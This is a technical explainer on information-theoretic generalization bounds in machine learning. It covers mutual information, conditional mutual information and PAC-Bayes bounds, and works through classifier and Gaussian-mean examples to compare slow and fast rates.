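# Slow and fast rates in information-theoretic generalization bounds

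## What the bounds measure

Machine learning fits a model to a finite set of examples and then applies it to new ones. The model usually does somewhat worse on the new examples, because some of the patterns it fitted appeared in the training set only by chance. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the model can do. The classical bounds, which go back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, depend on how rich the set of candidate models is, and they hold for every model in the set. They are usually too pessimistic for neural networks, because the set contains networks that would do terribly on new data, even though ordinary training on ordinary data rarely produces one.

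Information-theoretic bounds depend on how much information the trained model contains about the particular examples it was trained on. A model that contains little information about them cannot have fitted many of their quirks. Russo and Zou proved an early bound of this type in 2016, for analysts who take many measurements of a dataset and then pick one to report. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended it to learning algorithms in general. A separate line of research called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") had been producing very similar formulas since the late 1990s. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two approaches as one subject.

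The simplest information-theoretic bounds often shrink more slowly than the gap they bound. If the information stays fixed as the number n of training examples grows, these bounds shrink like 1/√n. In many problems, the true gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on training examples shrinks like 1/n. At n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

### A classifier and its error rate

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) introduces the subject with a disease classifier. A simpler version uses a blood test. A hospital has the records of n = 10,000 patients, each with a marker reading between 0 and 100 and a label, ill or healthy. A learning algorithm uses the records to choose a cutoff, and the resulting classifier flags everyone above the cutoff as ill.

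A loss measures how badly a model does on one example. Here it is 1 if the classifier misclassifies the patient and 0 otherwise, and every formula below assumes losses between 0 and 1. The training loss is the average loss on the n records, which for this classifier is its error rate on them. The population loss is the expected loss on a new patient from the same distribution. The theory assumes that all patients, old and new, are independent draws from that distribution, so the guarantees don't cover a high-altitude hospital where typical readings are different.

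Suppose the classifier misjudges 3% of the training records and would misjudge 5% of new patients. The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss, which is 2 percentage points here. Suppose also that the best possible cutoff would misjudge 4% of new patients. The excess risk is the population loss of the learned model minus that of the best model in the class, which is 1 percentage point here. The hospital can compute only the 3%, so a bound on the gap or the excess risk is useful.

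An algorithm can have a small gap and still produce a bad model. One that ignores the training records and always returns a cutoff of 100 has an average gap of exactly zero, because a fixed cutoff has the same expected loss on those records as on new patients, but it never detects an ill person. For algorithms that minimize the training loss, though, Xu and Raginsky point out that a bound on the average gap also bounds the average excess risk. The best cutoff for the population has a training loss that averages 4%, the same as its population loss. The minimizer's training loss is never higher than that cutoff's, so it averages at most 4%. The minimizer's average gap is therefore at least as large as its average excess risk, which is its average population loss minus 4%.

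From here on, "gap" means the gap averaged over training sets, and over any randomness in the algorithm, unless the text states otherwise.

### KL divergence and mutual information

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = average under P of log(P/Q).

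With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one bit is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Let P be a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q a fair coin. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The KL divergence between two coins is called the binary KL divergence. Swapping the coins gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is infinite when P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q, which causes considerable problems for the bounds below.

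The mutual information I(X;Y) between two random quantities is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions, which is what the joint distribution would be if they were independent. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a report of it that is right 90% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.37 nats. It would be 0.69 nats, or one bit, if the report were always right, and zero if it were right half the time.

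### Measuring dependence on the data

Write S for the training set, Z₁ to Zₙ for the examples in it, and W for the model, here the cutoff. The most direct measure of dependence is I(W;S), the mutual information between the model and the whole training set. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem of Xu and Raginsky becomes

|gap| ≤ √( I(W;S) / 2n ).

The square root comes from the proof, which the next section works through. Russo and Zou's version has the same form, but it assumes a finite list of candidate models and uses the mutual information between the chosen model and the training losses of all the candidates. That quantity is never larger than I(W;S), but it is usually harder to compute.

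When an algorithm chooses from k candidates, I(W;S) is at most log k, however it chooses. If the hospital considers only 1,000 possible cutoffs, the information is at most 6.9 nats, and the bound at n = 10,000 is at most 1.9 percentage points. This guarantee is useful and requires no knowledge of the disease.

Now suppose the cutoff can be any real number, and the algorithm puts it halfway between the average ill reading and the average healthy reading. The algorithm is deterministic, so a given training set produces one exact cutoff with probability 1. Across all training sets, that exact number has probability zero. The joint distribution of W and S is therefore concentrated on a set of pairs that has probability zero under the product distribution, and I(W;S) is infinite. Informally, the cutoff has infinitely many decimal places, and all of them depend on the data. The bound then gives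 the hospital no guarantee, even though a cutoff halfway between two averages of thousands of readings carries little risk of overfitting.

Real computers round numbers, which makes the information finite. But a 32-bit number can still carry up to 22 nats, and a network with a million such weights can carry up to 22 million. The problem also affects ordinary algorithms. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, cite a result of Bassily and others about cutoff rules like this one. It covers any algorithm that returns a cutoff with no training errors whenever one exists. For some distribution of patients, the algorithm's mutual information must be large, and it grows without limit, though very slowly, as the scale of possible readings gets finer. Cutoffs are among the easiest things to learn, so the problem here is with the measure.

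Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, measure the information between the model and one example at a time:

|gap| ≤ (1/n) × the sum over i of √( I(W;Zᵢ) / 2 ).

This helps because the other n − 1 examples act as noise, so someone who knows one patient's reading still knows little about the average. For an algorithm that outputs the average of n normally distributed readings, Bu and colleagues calculate I(W;Zᵢ) = ½ log(n/(n − 1)), about 0.00005 nats at n = 10,000. The sum over all the patients is about half a nat, whereas I(W;S) is infinite. They also prove that their bound is never worse than the one with I(W;S), because the I(W;Zᵢ) add up to no more than I(W;S) when the examples are independent, and the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

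The single-example measure can still be infinite. If the algorithm sets the cutoff at the highest healthy reading in the training set, any given healthy patient's reading has a small but positive chance of equaling the cutoff exactly. Under the product distribution, that match has probability zero, so I(W;Zᵢ) is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou explain that one real-valued data point already contains infinite information, so the measure is infinite for an algorithm that reveals a single patient's reading, even though one patient out of 10,000 hardly matters for generalization.

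Their remedy changes what there is to find out. Imagine 2n patients arranged in n pairs. This is the supersample. A fair coin flip for each pair decides which member goes into the training set, and the other member stays out as a "ghost". The n flips are the selection bits, U. Then show someone the entire supersample along with the trained model, and ask how much the model reveals about the flips. The answer is the conditional mutual information, or CMI:

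CMI = I(W; U | supersample).

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is defined by pairing each of the n independent training records with a second record that exists only in the proof, so no extra data has to be collected. It measures how much the model reveals about which record in each pair the algorithm used, when both records are known. There are two possibilities for each pair, so CMI is at most one bit per pair, or n bits (n log 2 nats) in total. It is also never larger than I(W;S), the mutual information between the model W and the training set S, which also counts what the model reveals about the records' contents.

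When the cutoff is the highest healthy reading in the training set, the CMI can be bounded by going through the healthy readings in the supersample from the highest down. The highest one was in the training set with probability one half, in which case it is the cutoff. Otherwise, the next one down is the cutoff with probability one half, and so on. Seeing the cutoff therefore reveals at most two flips on average. The CMI is at most 2 bits, about 1.4 nats, for a training set of any size, while both of the other measures are infinite.

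The basic CMI bound, again for losses between 0 and 1, is

|gap| ≤ √( 2 CMI / n ),

which comes to 1.7 points for those 2 bits at n = 10,000. The constant is worse than in the bound with I(W;S), by a factor of two once the square root is taken, because the proof compares two patients' losses and their difference ranges from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. At the maximum of n bits the right-hand side is √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18. An error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway, so this bound is vacuous: it is no better than what is known without looking at the data. An algorithm that stores its training set word for word ends up there, as it should. CMI also has smaller relatives that replace the model with its predictions or its losses on the supersample, and Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, set out the order in which they tighten.

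### Priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes uses two distributions over models. The prior is a reference distribution, normally fixed before anyone looks at the training data, and the posterior is the distribution that training produces. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorems do not require the posterior to follow from Bayes' rule or the prior to express anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds with a bad prior, but it is weaker.

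Suppose the prior for the blood test's cutoff is uniform from 0 to 100, and training narrows it to an interval of width 1, from which the hospital picks a cutoff at random. The KL divergence from posterior to prior is then log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. It would be 9.2 nats for an interval of width 0.01. For a single exact cutoff it would be infinite, as before, which is why PAC-Bayes works with randomized models.

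A standard PAC-Bayes bound, in the form that Hellström and colleagues derive, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set:

population loss ≤ training loss + √( (KL + log(√n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Both losses are averages over the posterior. The bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the hospital may look at its data before searching for the posterior with the best guarantee.

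KL to a prior and mutual information look like different quantities, but one is a special case of the other. Split the ratio posterior/prior into two factors: the posterior divided by the average posterior, and the average posterior divided by the prior. The average posterior here is P_W, the distribution of the model over all the training sets the hospital might have drawn. Taking logarithms and averaging gives an identity that Xu and Raginsky use:

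average KL(posterior‖prior) = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖prior).

The last term is never negative, and it vanishes when the prior is P_W itself. So the mutual information is the expected KL divergence to the best possible prior. Suppose that, across training sets, the learned interval is equally likely to be any of the ten unit intervals between 40 and 50. With the even prior on 0 to 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats for every training set. With an even prior on 40 to 50, it is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which equals I(W;S). The other 2.3 nats come from not knowing in advance roughly where cutoffs end up.

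The best prior depends on the unknown distribution of patients, so in practice nobody can write it down. The expected KL divergence to any prior that can be written down is an upper bound on the mutual information. CMI is likewise the expected KL divergence to the best prior, but this prior may depend on the supersample, though not on the coin flips. Audibert in 2004 and Catoni in 2007 used priors of essentially this type in PAC-Bayes, well before the term CMI existed.

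### Average bounds and high-probability bounds

The bounds with I(W;S), I(W;Zᵢ) and CMI limit the average gap over training sets, but the hospital has only one training set. If half of all training sets gave a gap of +5 points and the other half −5, the average gap would be zero, but the hospital's own gap would still be 5 points in one direction or the other.

How much this matters depends on the measure. For I(W;S), Xu and Raginsky show that adding log 2 to the information term is enough to bound the average absolute gap, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel. A guarantee for nearly every training set is much looser. With 10 nats and n = 10,000, the bound on the average gap is 2.2 points, while their high-probability theorem gives about 20 points at 95% confidence. Mutual information is also an average over training sets, and an average of 10 nats allows one training set in twenty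 to have a KL divergence of nearly 200. PAC-Bayes avoids this by using the KL divergence for the actual training set. If that is 10 nats, the PAC-Bayes bound above gives 3.0 points at the same confidence, though it applies to the average over the posterior and not to one model drawn from it.

A bound on the average gap that uses single-example information cannot, in general, be converted into one that holds with high probability. Hellström and colleagues report a counterexample, due to Harutyunyan and others, in which the model is independent of each training example taken individually, yet the gap is large with substantial probability. The average gap is zero, as the bound of Bu and colleagues requires. The model depends on the examples only in combination, so measuring its information about each one separately does not detect the dependence.

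### Slow and fast rates

A bound's information term is the mutual information or KL divergence it contains. A square-root bound, also called a slow-rate bound, limits the generalization gap by something of order √(information term / n), where n is the number of training examples. A fast-rate bound has an n-dependent part of order (information term) / n. The two rates differ only in the square root, which is much larger than the ratio itself when the ratio is small.

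With 10 nats and n = 10,000, the ratio I(W;S)/n is 0.001. Ten nats is enough to single out one of about 22,000 candidates, or to narrow the cutoff to a 22,000th of its range. The square-root bound is √(10/20,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Hellström and colleagues also give a fast-rate bound for algorithms with zero training loss, 2I(W;S)/n, which is 0.2 points here.

"Slow" and "fast" describe a bound's formula, but the rate at which the bound shrinks also depends on how its information term changes with n. If the information term grows like n^a, the square-root bound shrinks like n^(−(1 − a)/2) and the fast-rate bound like n^(−(1 − a)). The fast-rate bound shrinks like 1/n only when a = 0, meaning the information stays bounded. When a = 1/2, it shrinks like 1/√n, which is the square-root bound's rate when the information is bounded. When a = 1, neither bound shrinks. If the information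 grows like log n, the fast-rate bound is larger than 1/n by only a factor of log n.

Here is what happens to the two bounds when the hospital goes from 10,000 patients to a million, starting from 10 nats in each case (so from 2.2 and 0.2 points):

| Growth of the information term | Information at n = 1,000,000 | Square-root bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 10 nats | 0.22 points | 0.002 points |
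| Like √n (a = 1/2) | 100 nats | 0.71 points | 0.02 points |
| Like n (a = 1) | 1,000 nats | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |

A fast-rate bound does not by itself guarantee that the generalization error shrinks at a fast rate. The guarantee also depends on how the information term behaves for the algorithm in question, and for many algorithms this is harder to establish than the bound.

Fast-rate bounds also tend to multiply the training loss by a constant greater than 1, which is why the definition covers only the part of the bound that depends on n. One of Steinke and Zakynthinou's CMI bounds is population loss ≤ 2 × training loss + 3 CMI/n. The doubling has no effect if the algorithm makes no training errors. For the hospital's classifier, with 3% training error and a CMI of 10 nats, the bound gives 6.3% at n = 10,000, somewhat better than the 7.5% from the square-root CMI bound. With a million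 patients and the same CMI, the fast-rate bound falls only to 6.0%, while the square-root bound falls to 3.4%.

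## Choosing between two equally good predictors, where the square root is correct

The square root in the basic bound comes from one step of its proof. For some learning problems that step is nearly tight, and the gap itself shrinks like 1/√n. The simplest such problem is a choice between two equally good predictors.

### Where the square root comes from

The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one. In the real run, the model W is trained on the training set S, and P is their joint distribution. In the imaginary run, W is trained on some other training set, so it is independent of S and its average gap on S is zero. Q is the joint distribution of W and S in this case. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is I(W;S), by definition. The proof has to show that because the average gap is zero under Q, it is small under P when P is close to Q.

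Xu and Raginsky do this with the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any function F with finite averages,

average of F under P ≤ D(P‖Q) + log(average of e^F under Q).

Let F be λ times (population loss − training loss), for any λ > 0. The left side is then λ times the gap, and D(P‖Q) is I(W;S). The last term depends only on how much the training loss fluctuates when the model is independent of the training set.

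Losses between 0 and 1 cannot fluctuate very much. By a result called Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (mean loss − loss)) is at most t²/8, for every t. Statisticians call a quantity with this kind of guarantee sub-Gaussian, because its large deviations are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. The training loss averages n independent losses, so each one enters with t = λ/n, and the n contributions add up to at most n × (λ/n)²/8 = λ²/(8n). Dividing everything by λ gives the form in which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present the argument:

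gap ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λ/(8n), for every λ > 0.

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(8n × I(W;S)), where it is √(I(W;S)/(2n)). Repeating the argument with −λ limits the gap in the other direction. With I(W;S) = 10 nats and n = 10,000, the best λ is 894 and each term is 1.1 percentage points, so they add up to the 2.2 points in the previous section.

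The same formula can't give a rate of 1/n if the information stays fixed. The first term is of order 1/n only when λ grows at least in proportion to n, but at λ = n the second term is 1/8, however large n is. With 10 nats of information and 10,000 examples, the bound is then 0.1 points plus 12.5 points.

The fluctuation term λ/(8n) is the obstacle to a fast rate, so every fast-rate method has to remove it. Sharpening Hoeffding's lemma would not help in general. When λ is small compared with n, the exact term is about λ/2 times the variance of the training loss. For a predictor that is wrong half the time, that variance is 1/(4n), so the exact term is still about λ/(8n).

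### Two useless predictors

Suppose the hospital has two candidate rules for spotting ill patients. One flags everyone whose phone number ends in an odd digit, and the other flags everyone whose record number does. Each rule misclassifies half of all patients, and their mistakes are independent. The learner keeps the rule that made fewer mistakes on the n training records, and tosses a coin if they tie.

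Both rules have a population loss of 50%, so the learner's excess risk is exactly zero whichever it keeps. The gap is still positive on average, because the learner keeps the rule with the lower training loss. Each training loss is roughly normal around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The two differ by 1/√(πn) on average, so the lower one averages half that distance below 50%, and the average gap is about 1/(2√(πn)), or 0.28/√n.

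The mutual information I(W;S) between the chosen predictor and the sample is almost exactly log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, reduced slightly by ties. The square-root bound is therefore √(log 2/(2n)), or about 0.59/√n. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.59 percentage points, about twice the true generalization gap of 0.28 points. The ratio I(W;S)/n is only 0.007 points.

The gap here is 41 times I(W;S)/n, so I(W;S)/n is not a valid bound on it. No constant multiple of I(W;S)/n works for every n, because the ratio grows like √n and reaches about 400 with a million records. Measuring the information one example at a time, as Bu and colleagues do, lowers the square-root bound to about 0.40 points but does not change its rate.

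Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a lower bound for a similar problem in which the two predictors always contradict each other, as when one rule flags odd phone numbers and the other flags even ones. The information is again at most log 2. If the losses are 0 and 1, the gap is at least 1/(2√(2n)). At n = 10,000 that is 0.35 percentage points, and the square-root bound is still 0.59. For every n, the bound is at most 1.7 times the actual gap.

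These examples depend heavily on the two predictors being equally good. If one rule is wrong on 49.5% of patients and the other on 50.5%, with independent mistakes, a learner with 10,000 records picks the better one 92% of the time. The information falls to 0.28 nats, the gap to 0.10 points and the bound to 0.37 points. With error rates of 49% and 51%, the gap is only 0.005 points. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, make the same point about scientists who report the gene most correlated with weight loss. When one gene clearly stands out, the choice depends less on noise, and the reported correlation is less inflated. For any fixed difference between two predictors, the gap eventually shrinks much faster than 1/n. But a bound for all distributions must also cover ties, and for every n some pairs of predictors are close enough to be effectively tied.

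### The best of k

More candidates make the gap larger and the bound more accurate. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who draws k independent normal estimates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and reports the largest. Each estimate is equally likely to be the largest, so the choice carries exactly log k nats of information. Their bound on the average reported value is σ√(2 log k), and the ratio of the bound to the true average approaches 1 as k grows.

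Training losses of k useless predictors behave in nearly the same way, with σ = 1/(2√n), and the bound becomes √(log k/(2n)). These are the figures for n = 10,000, with the true gaps calculated from the normal approximation:

| Useless predictors | Information | True gap | Square-root bound | Information / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 nats | 0.28 points | 0.59 points | 0.007 points |
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.77 points | 1.07 points | 0.02 points |
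| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 1.62 points | 1.86 points | 0.07 points |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 2.43 points | 2.63 points | 0.14 points |

Cutoffs that are close together make nearly the same mistakes, so a hospital that chooses among 1,000 of them probably has a much smaller gap than the earlier bound of 1.9 points. But a bound that depends only on the number of candidates could not be much lower, because choosing among 1,000 unrelated and useless rules would produce a gap of 1.6 points.

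Some randomness in the choice lowers the bound slightly. If the analyst reports one of the ten largest of 1,000 estimates, chosen at random, the information drops from log 1,000 to log 100, and the bound for the hospital's version drops from 1.86 to 1.52 points.

### What a faster bound has to change

Bounded information alone cannot guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than 1/√n. A fast-rate bound must either limit some other quantity or rely on an assumption that the two useless rules violate.

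Steinke and Zakynthinou's fast-rate bound doubles the training loss, so it limits a quantity other than the generalization gap. It holds for the two useless rules, but only because it allows a population loss of more than 99% when the actual loss is 50%. The fast-rate bound 2I(W;S)/n assumes a training loss of zero, which excludes these rules.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, keep the square root but change the assumption. They subtract the best model's loss from the learned model's loss on each example and require the difference to be sub-Gaussian. If the learned model approaches the best one as n grows, the difference fluctuates less, and the bound can shrink like 1/n. The two useless rules do not get this faster rate, because either one counts as the best, yet they disagree on half of all patients no matter how many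 training records there are. The pair violates the Bernstein condition (see the later section on noisy labels), which requires a model with small excess risk to have losses close to the best model's.

The learner can also rely less on the data. The Gibbs algorithm picks each predictor with probability proportional to e^(−β × training loss), times a prior weight if there is one, so a small β makes the choice nearly random. Xu and Raginsky quote a bound of β/(2n) on this algorithm's gap. For the two useless rules with β = 10 and n = 10,000, the true gap is about 0.013 points. The square-root bound does well here too, at 0.018 points, because the information, about 0.0006 nats in this case, now shrinks like 1/n instead of staying fixed.

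Such a learner learns very little from the data. Given the rules with error rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, it picks the better one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 92% for the learner that picks the rule with the lower training loss. The learner makes good use of the data only if β grows with n. When Xu and Raginsky choose β to balance the two concerns for k predictors, it grows like √(n log k), and their guarantee on the excess risk is again of order √(log k/n).

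### Other divergences

KL divergence is only one way to compare the real training run with the imaginary one, so we can ask whether another would give a faster rate. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) considers many alternatives. A change-of-measure inequality bounds the probability of an event under P, using its probability under Q and a divergence between P and Q. Here the event is that the gap on a single training set exceeds η in either direction, which has probability at most 2e^(−2nη²) under Q.

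Their method has one main step. Replace the whole outcome with a yes-or-no answer: did the event happen? Discarding detail in this way can never increase the divergence. For KL, it follows that the binary KL divergence between the event's two probabilities is at most I(W;S). Liu and colleagues apply the same step to the other divergences. Their results for KL and for the χ² divergence (the average squared ratio of P to Q, minus 1) equal the best already known, and most of the rest are tighter than earlier ones. They also have a new inequality for the "hockey-stick" divergence, which measures by how much the ratio of P to Q exceeds a chosen threshold γ:

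P(event) ≤ γ × Q(event) + hockey-stick divergence.

The choice of divergence affects the tail bounds. For the two useless rules with n = 10,000, the KL inequality lets the hospital rule out a gap larger than 3.0 points with 95% confidence, and the χ² inequality lowers that to 1.8. The ratio of P to Q never exceeds 2, so the hockey-stick divergence at γ = 2 is zero, and the new inequality gives 1.5 points. The correct answer is about 1.0. An older bound, based on a measure called maximal leakage, also gives 1.5 points, so here the new inequality improves on KL but not on every earlier bound.

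None of this changes the 1/√n rate. With a million records, each of those figures would be a tenth as large. The divergences barely depend on n in this problem, and n otherwise enters only through 2e^(−2nη²), the chance that a predictor chosen without looking at the data has an unlucky training set. That probability stays the same when n rises a hundredfold and η falls tenfold. Liu and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound is also of order 1/√n.

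The method of Liu and colleagues also bounds the average absolute gap, but less tightly than the corresponding theorem of Xu and Raginsky. For the two useless rules, the bounds are 4.2 and 0.83 points respectively. Liu and colleagues' derivation ends with √n in the denominator, so the n in their printed bound, which makes it look like a fast rate, is a misprint.

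## Estimating a Gaussian mean, where the square root is loose

For the two useless rules, the square-root bound stays within a factor of about two of the true gap at every sample size. In many other problems the gap shrinks like 1/n, and the same bound becomes looser relative to the gap as the training set grows. The usual example is estimating a Gaussian mean by averaging the samples. Bu and colleagues introduced it to this literature, and later papers on fast rates often use it as a test case.

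Suppose the hospital wants a single number W that predicts a healthy patient's marker reading. Readings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the loss on a patient with reading z is (W − z)². The learner outputs the average of its n training readings, which minimizes the training loss.

W varies around μ with variance σ²/n. A new reading is independent of W, so the population loss averages σ² + σ²/n. W is computed from the training readings, so it fits them slightly better than μ does, and the training loss averages σ² − σ²/n. The gap is 2σ²/n. The best prediction is μ, with a loss of σ², so the excess risk is σ²/n. This calculation uses only the variance, so other distributions with the same variance give the same gap. Lu and colleagues, for example, run the test with coin flips.

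### What the standard bounds give

As before, I(W;S) is infinite. The CMI is always n bits, because an exact average of real-valued readings reveals which member of every pair the learner used. The CMI bound therefore doesn't shrink with n, as Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023) point out in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem*. The single-example information is still ½ ln(n/(n − 1)) nats, or about 1/(2n).

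Squared losses have no upper limit, so the single-example bound needs a more general form. Call a quantity sub-Gaussian with parameter s² if the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (quantity − its mean)) is at most s²t²/2 for every t. Hoeffding's lemma gives s² = 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1. If the loss has parameter s² when the model and the example are independent, then

gap ≤ (1/n) × the sum over i of √( 2s² I(W;Zᵢ) ).

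Wu and colleagues work out s² for the squared loss. The difference between W and an independent reading is normal with variance (1 + 1/n)σ², which leads to s² = 2(1 + 1/n)²σ⁴. (The squared loss has too heavy an upper tail to be sub-Gaussian in the strict sense, but an upper bound on the gap uses only negative t, where the inequality holds.) The bound is then

gap ≤ σ² (1 + 1/n) √( 2 ln(n/(n − 1)) ) ≈ σ² √(2/n).

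At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0141σ², while the true gap is 0.0002σ². The bound is 7 times too large with 100 readings, 71 times with 10,000 and about 700 times with a million.

The information is small enough for a fast rate, so the slow rate comes from s². Nearly all of the variation in the loss comes from the new patient's own reading, which would vary just as much if the hospital already knew μ, so more training data doesn't reduce that variation.

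### Subtracting the best model's loss

The repair by Wu and colleagues, which they published in its journal version in 2025, keeps the formula and applies it to the excess loss:

r = (W − z)² − (μ − z)² = (W − μ)² − 2(W − μ)(z − μ).

Subtracting the loss of μ leaves the gap unchanged, because μ doesn't depend on the training set, so its loss has the same average on training readings as on new ones. Both remaining terms in r contain W − μ, which is typically about σ/√n. The variance of r is therefore about 4σ⁴/n, while the variance of the loss itself is about 2σ⁴.

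Wu and colleagues use 8σ⁴/n as the sub-Gaussian parameter, twice the variance, which leaves a margin for smaller terms. There are now two factors of about 1/n under the square root, one from the parameter and one from the information, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ σ² √( (8/n) ln(n/(n − 1)) ) ≤ 2.83σ²/(n − 1).

An earlier conference paper, *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022), used the approximate parameter 4σ⁴/n, without the margin. For large n, the resulting bound is about 2σ²/n, which is the true gap.

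The choice of excess loss may look arbitrary, but the Donsker–Varadhan formula nearly dictates it. The formula becomes an equality when F is the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, plus any constant. In this problem, Wu and colleagues calculate that logarithm as

−r/(2σ²) − (W − Zᵢ)²/(2σ²(n − 1)) + a constant.

The second term is smaller by a factor of n − 1, so the best F is almost exactly a multiple of the excess loss. With n = 100, the information per example is 0.005025 nats. The formula recovers 0.005000 nats when F is −r/(2σ²), but only 0.0001 nats, or 2% of the information, when F is the raw loss times its best multiplier.

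The same calculation also gives a lower bound. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithm, and putting this into the equality case gives

gap ≥ 2σ² × ((n − 1)/n²) × the sum over i of I(W;Zᵢ).

This is about σ²/n, half the true gap. The single-example information therefore determines the rate from both sides, though not the constant.

### A condition for the fast rate

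The repaired bound still has a square root, and its rate depends on how s² changes with n, which someone has to work out for each problem. Wu and colleagues also propose a condition whose constants don't involve n. The (η,c)-central condition requires that, when the model and the example are independent,

log(average of e^(−ηr)) ≤ −cη × (average of r),

for some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1. The average of r is the excess risk, which must be positive. If r never fluctuated, the left side would be exactly −η times the excess risk, and fluctuations can only raise it. The condition lets them use up at most a fraction 1 − c of that amount. In other words, the excess loss may fluctuate only in proportion to the excess risk.

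Setting F = −ηr in the Donsker–Varadhan formula and rearranging gives

gap ≤ ((1 − c)/c) × training excess + (1/(cηn)) × the sum over i of I(W;Zᵢ),

where the training excess is the learner's average training loss minus that of the best model. For a learner that minimizes the training loss it is never positive, so the first term can only help. The second term has no square root.

Gaussian mean estimation satisfies the condition. With η = 1/(8σ²) and c = ½, the bound is about 7σ²/n. Doubling η lowers the bound to about 3σ²/n for large n, which matches a figure in the conference paper.

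Applying the same condition to the raw loss doesn't give a fast rate. For fixed η and c, the bound levels off at ((1 − c)/c)σ² as the sample size n grows. Letting η shrink with n removes that floor, but the rate is again 1/√n.

### Which problems meet it

Linear regression with one input, fixed input values and normal noise of variance σ² meets the condition. The true gap is 2σ²/n, and the bound is about 4σ²/n if no single input value dominates the others. Wu and colleagues also test logistic regression with two inputs and bounded weights, training 500 models at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 500. At η = 0.8, they estimate c ≈ 0.385 at every sample size, and the gap and the bound both seem to fall like 1/n. They warn that the mutual information estimates need more rigorous study to confirm the rate.

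The contrast between fast and slow rates is clearest when a learner must choose between the predictions 1 and −1 for normal readings with variance 1. If the true mean is 1, the condition holds, and both the gap and the bound shrink like e^(−n/2)/√n, far faster than 1/n. If the true mean is 0, the two predictions are equally good, so the excess risk is zero whichever the learner picks. But r still fluctuates, so the condition fails for every η, and the gap is √(8/(πn)), a slow rate. The condition fails for the same reason in the example of the two useless rules, and when a learner picks the largest of several measurements with equal means.

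Wu and colleagues consider exact ties rare, but they suggest that something similar may matter in deep learning, where training can end at many different models with very low excess risk. Near-ties also loosen the bound. With a true mean of 0.01, the condition holds only for η below 0.005, and the multiplier 1/(cη) in the bound is at least about 800. With a true mean of 1, it can be as low as 10. The constants don't depend on n, but they depend heavily on how easy it is to tell the models apart.

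A weaker version of the condition covers cases in between. It allows a slack ε in the excess risk and lets η scale as ε^(1 − β), for some β between 0 and 1. Balancing the slack against the information term gives a gap of order I(W;Zᵢ)^(1/(2 − β)). If the information per example is of order 1/n, the rate is 1/n for β = 1, n^(−2/3) for β = ½ and 1/√n for β = 0. The exponent β plays the same role in the Bernstein condition (see the later section on noisy labels).

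### Does the repair assume its conclusion?

One can object that the first repair, with its shrinking s², assumes the fast rate it is meant to prove. The excess loss fluctuates little only because W is already close to μ. Its variance is roughly 4σ² times the excess risk, so if the variance shrinks like 1/n, the excess risk does too.

The objection is partly right, though I(W;Zᵢ) must also be small. But the proof needs only a reference that doesn't depend on the training set, so any fixed number v can replace the best model μ. This adds about 4σ²(v − μ)² to the variance. If v is σ/√n away from μ, the bound grows by about 40%. If v stays a fixed distance from μ as n grows, the rate slows to 1/√n.

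The learner also doesn't have to be nearly optimal. Suppose it adds 5σ to its average. Its excess risk never falls below 25σ², but its gap is still 2σ²/n, and using μ + 5σ as the reference gives a bound of about 10σ²/n. The repair does assume that the learner's output settles near some fixed model, but this is a weaker assumption than near-optimality.

The central condition can be verified here without assuming that the excess risk is small. For any fixed prediction w, however far from μ, the logarithm of the average of e^(−ηr) is exactly −(1 − 2ησ²)η times the excess risk of w, so the condition holds with c = 1 − 2ησ² whenever η is below 1/(2σ²). Averaging over the learner's random output lowers c slightly. At η = 1/(4σ²), c falls from 0.50 to 0.45 with one training example, and by less with more. Together, the condition and the small information then imply that the excess risk is small.

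### Other routes to the right rate

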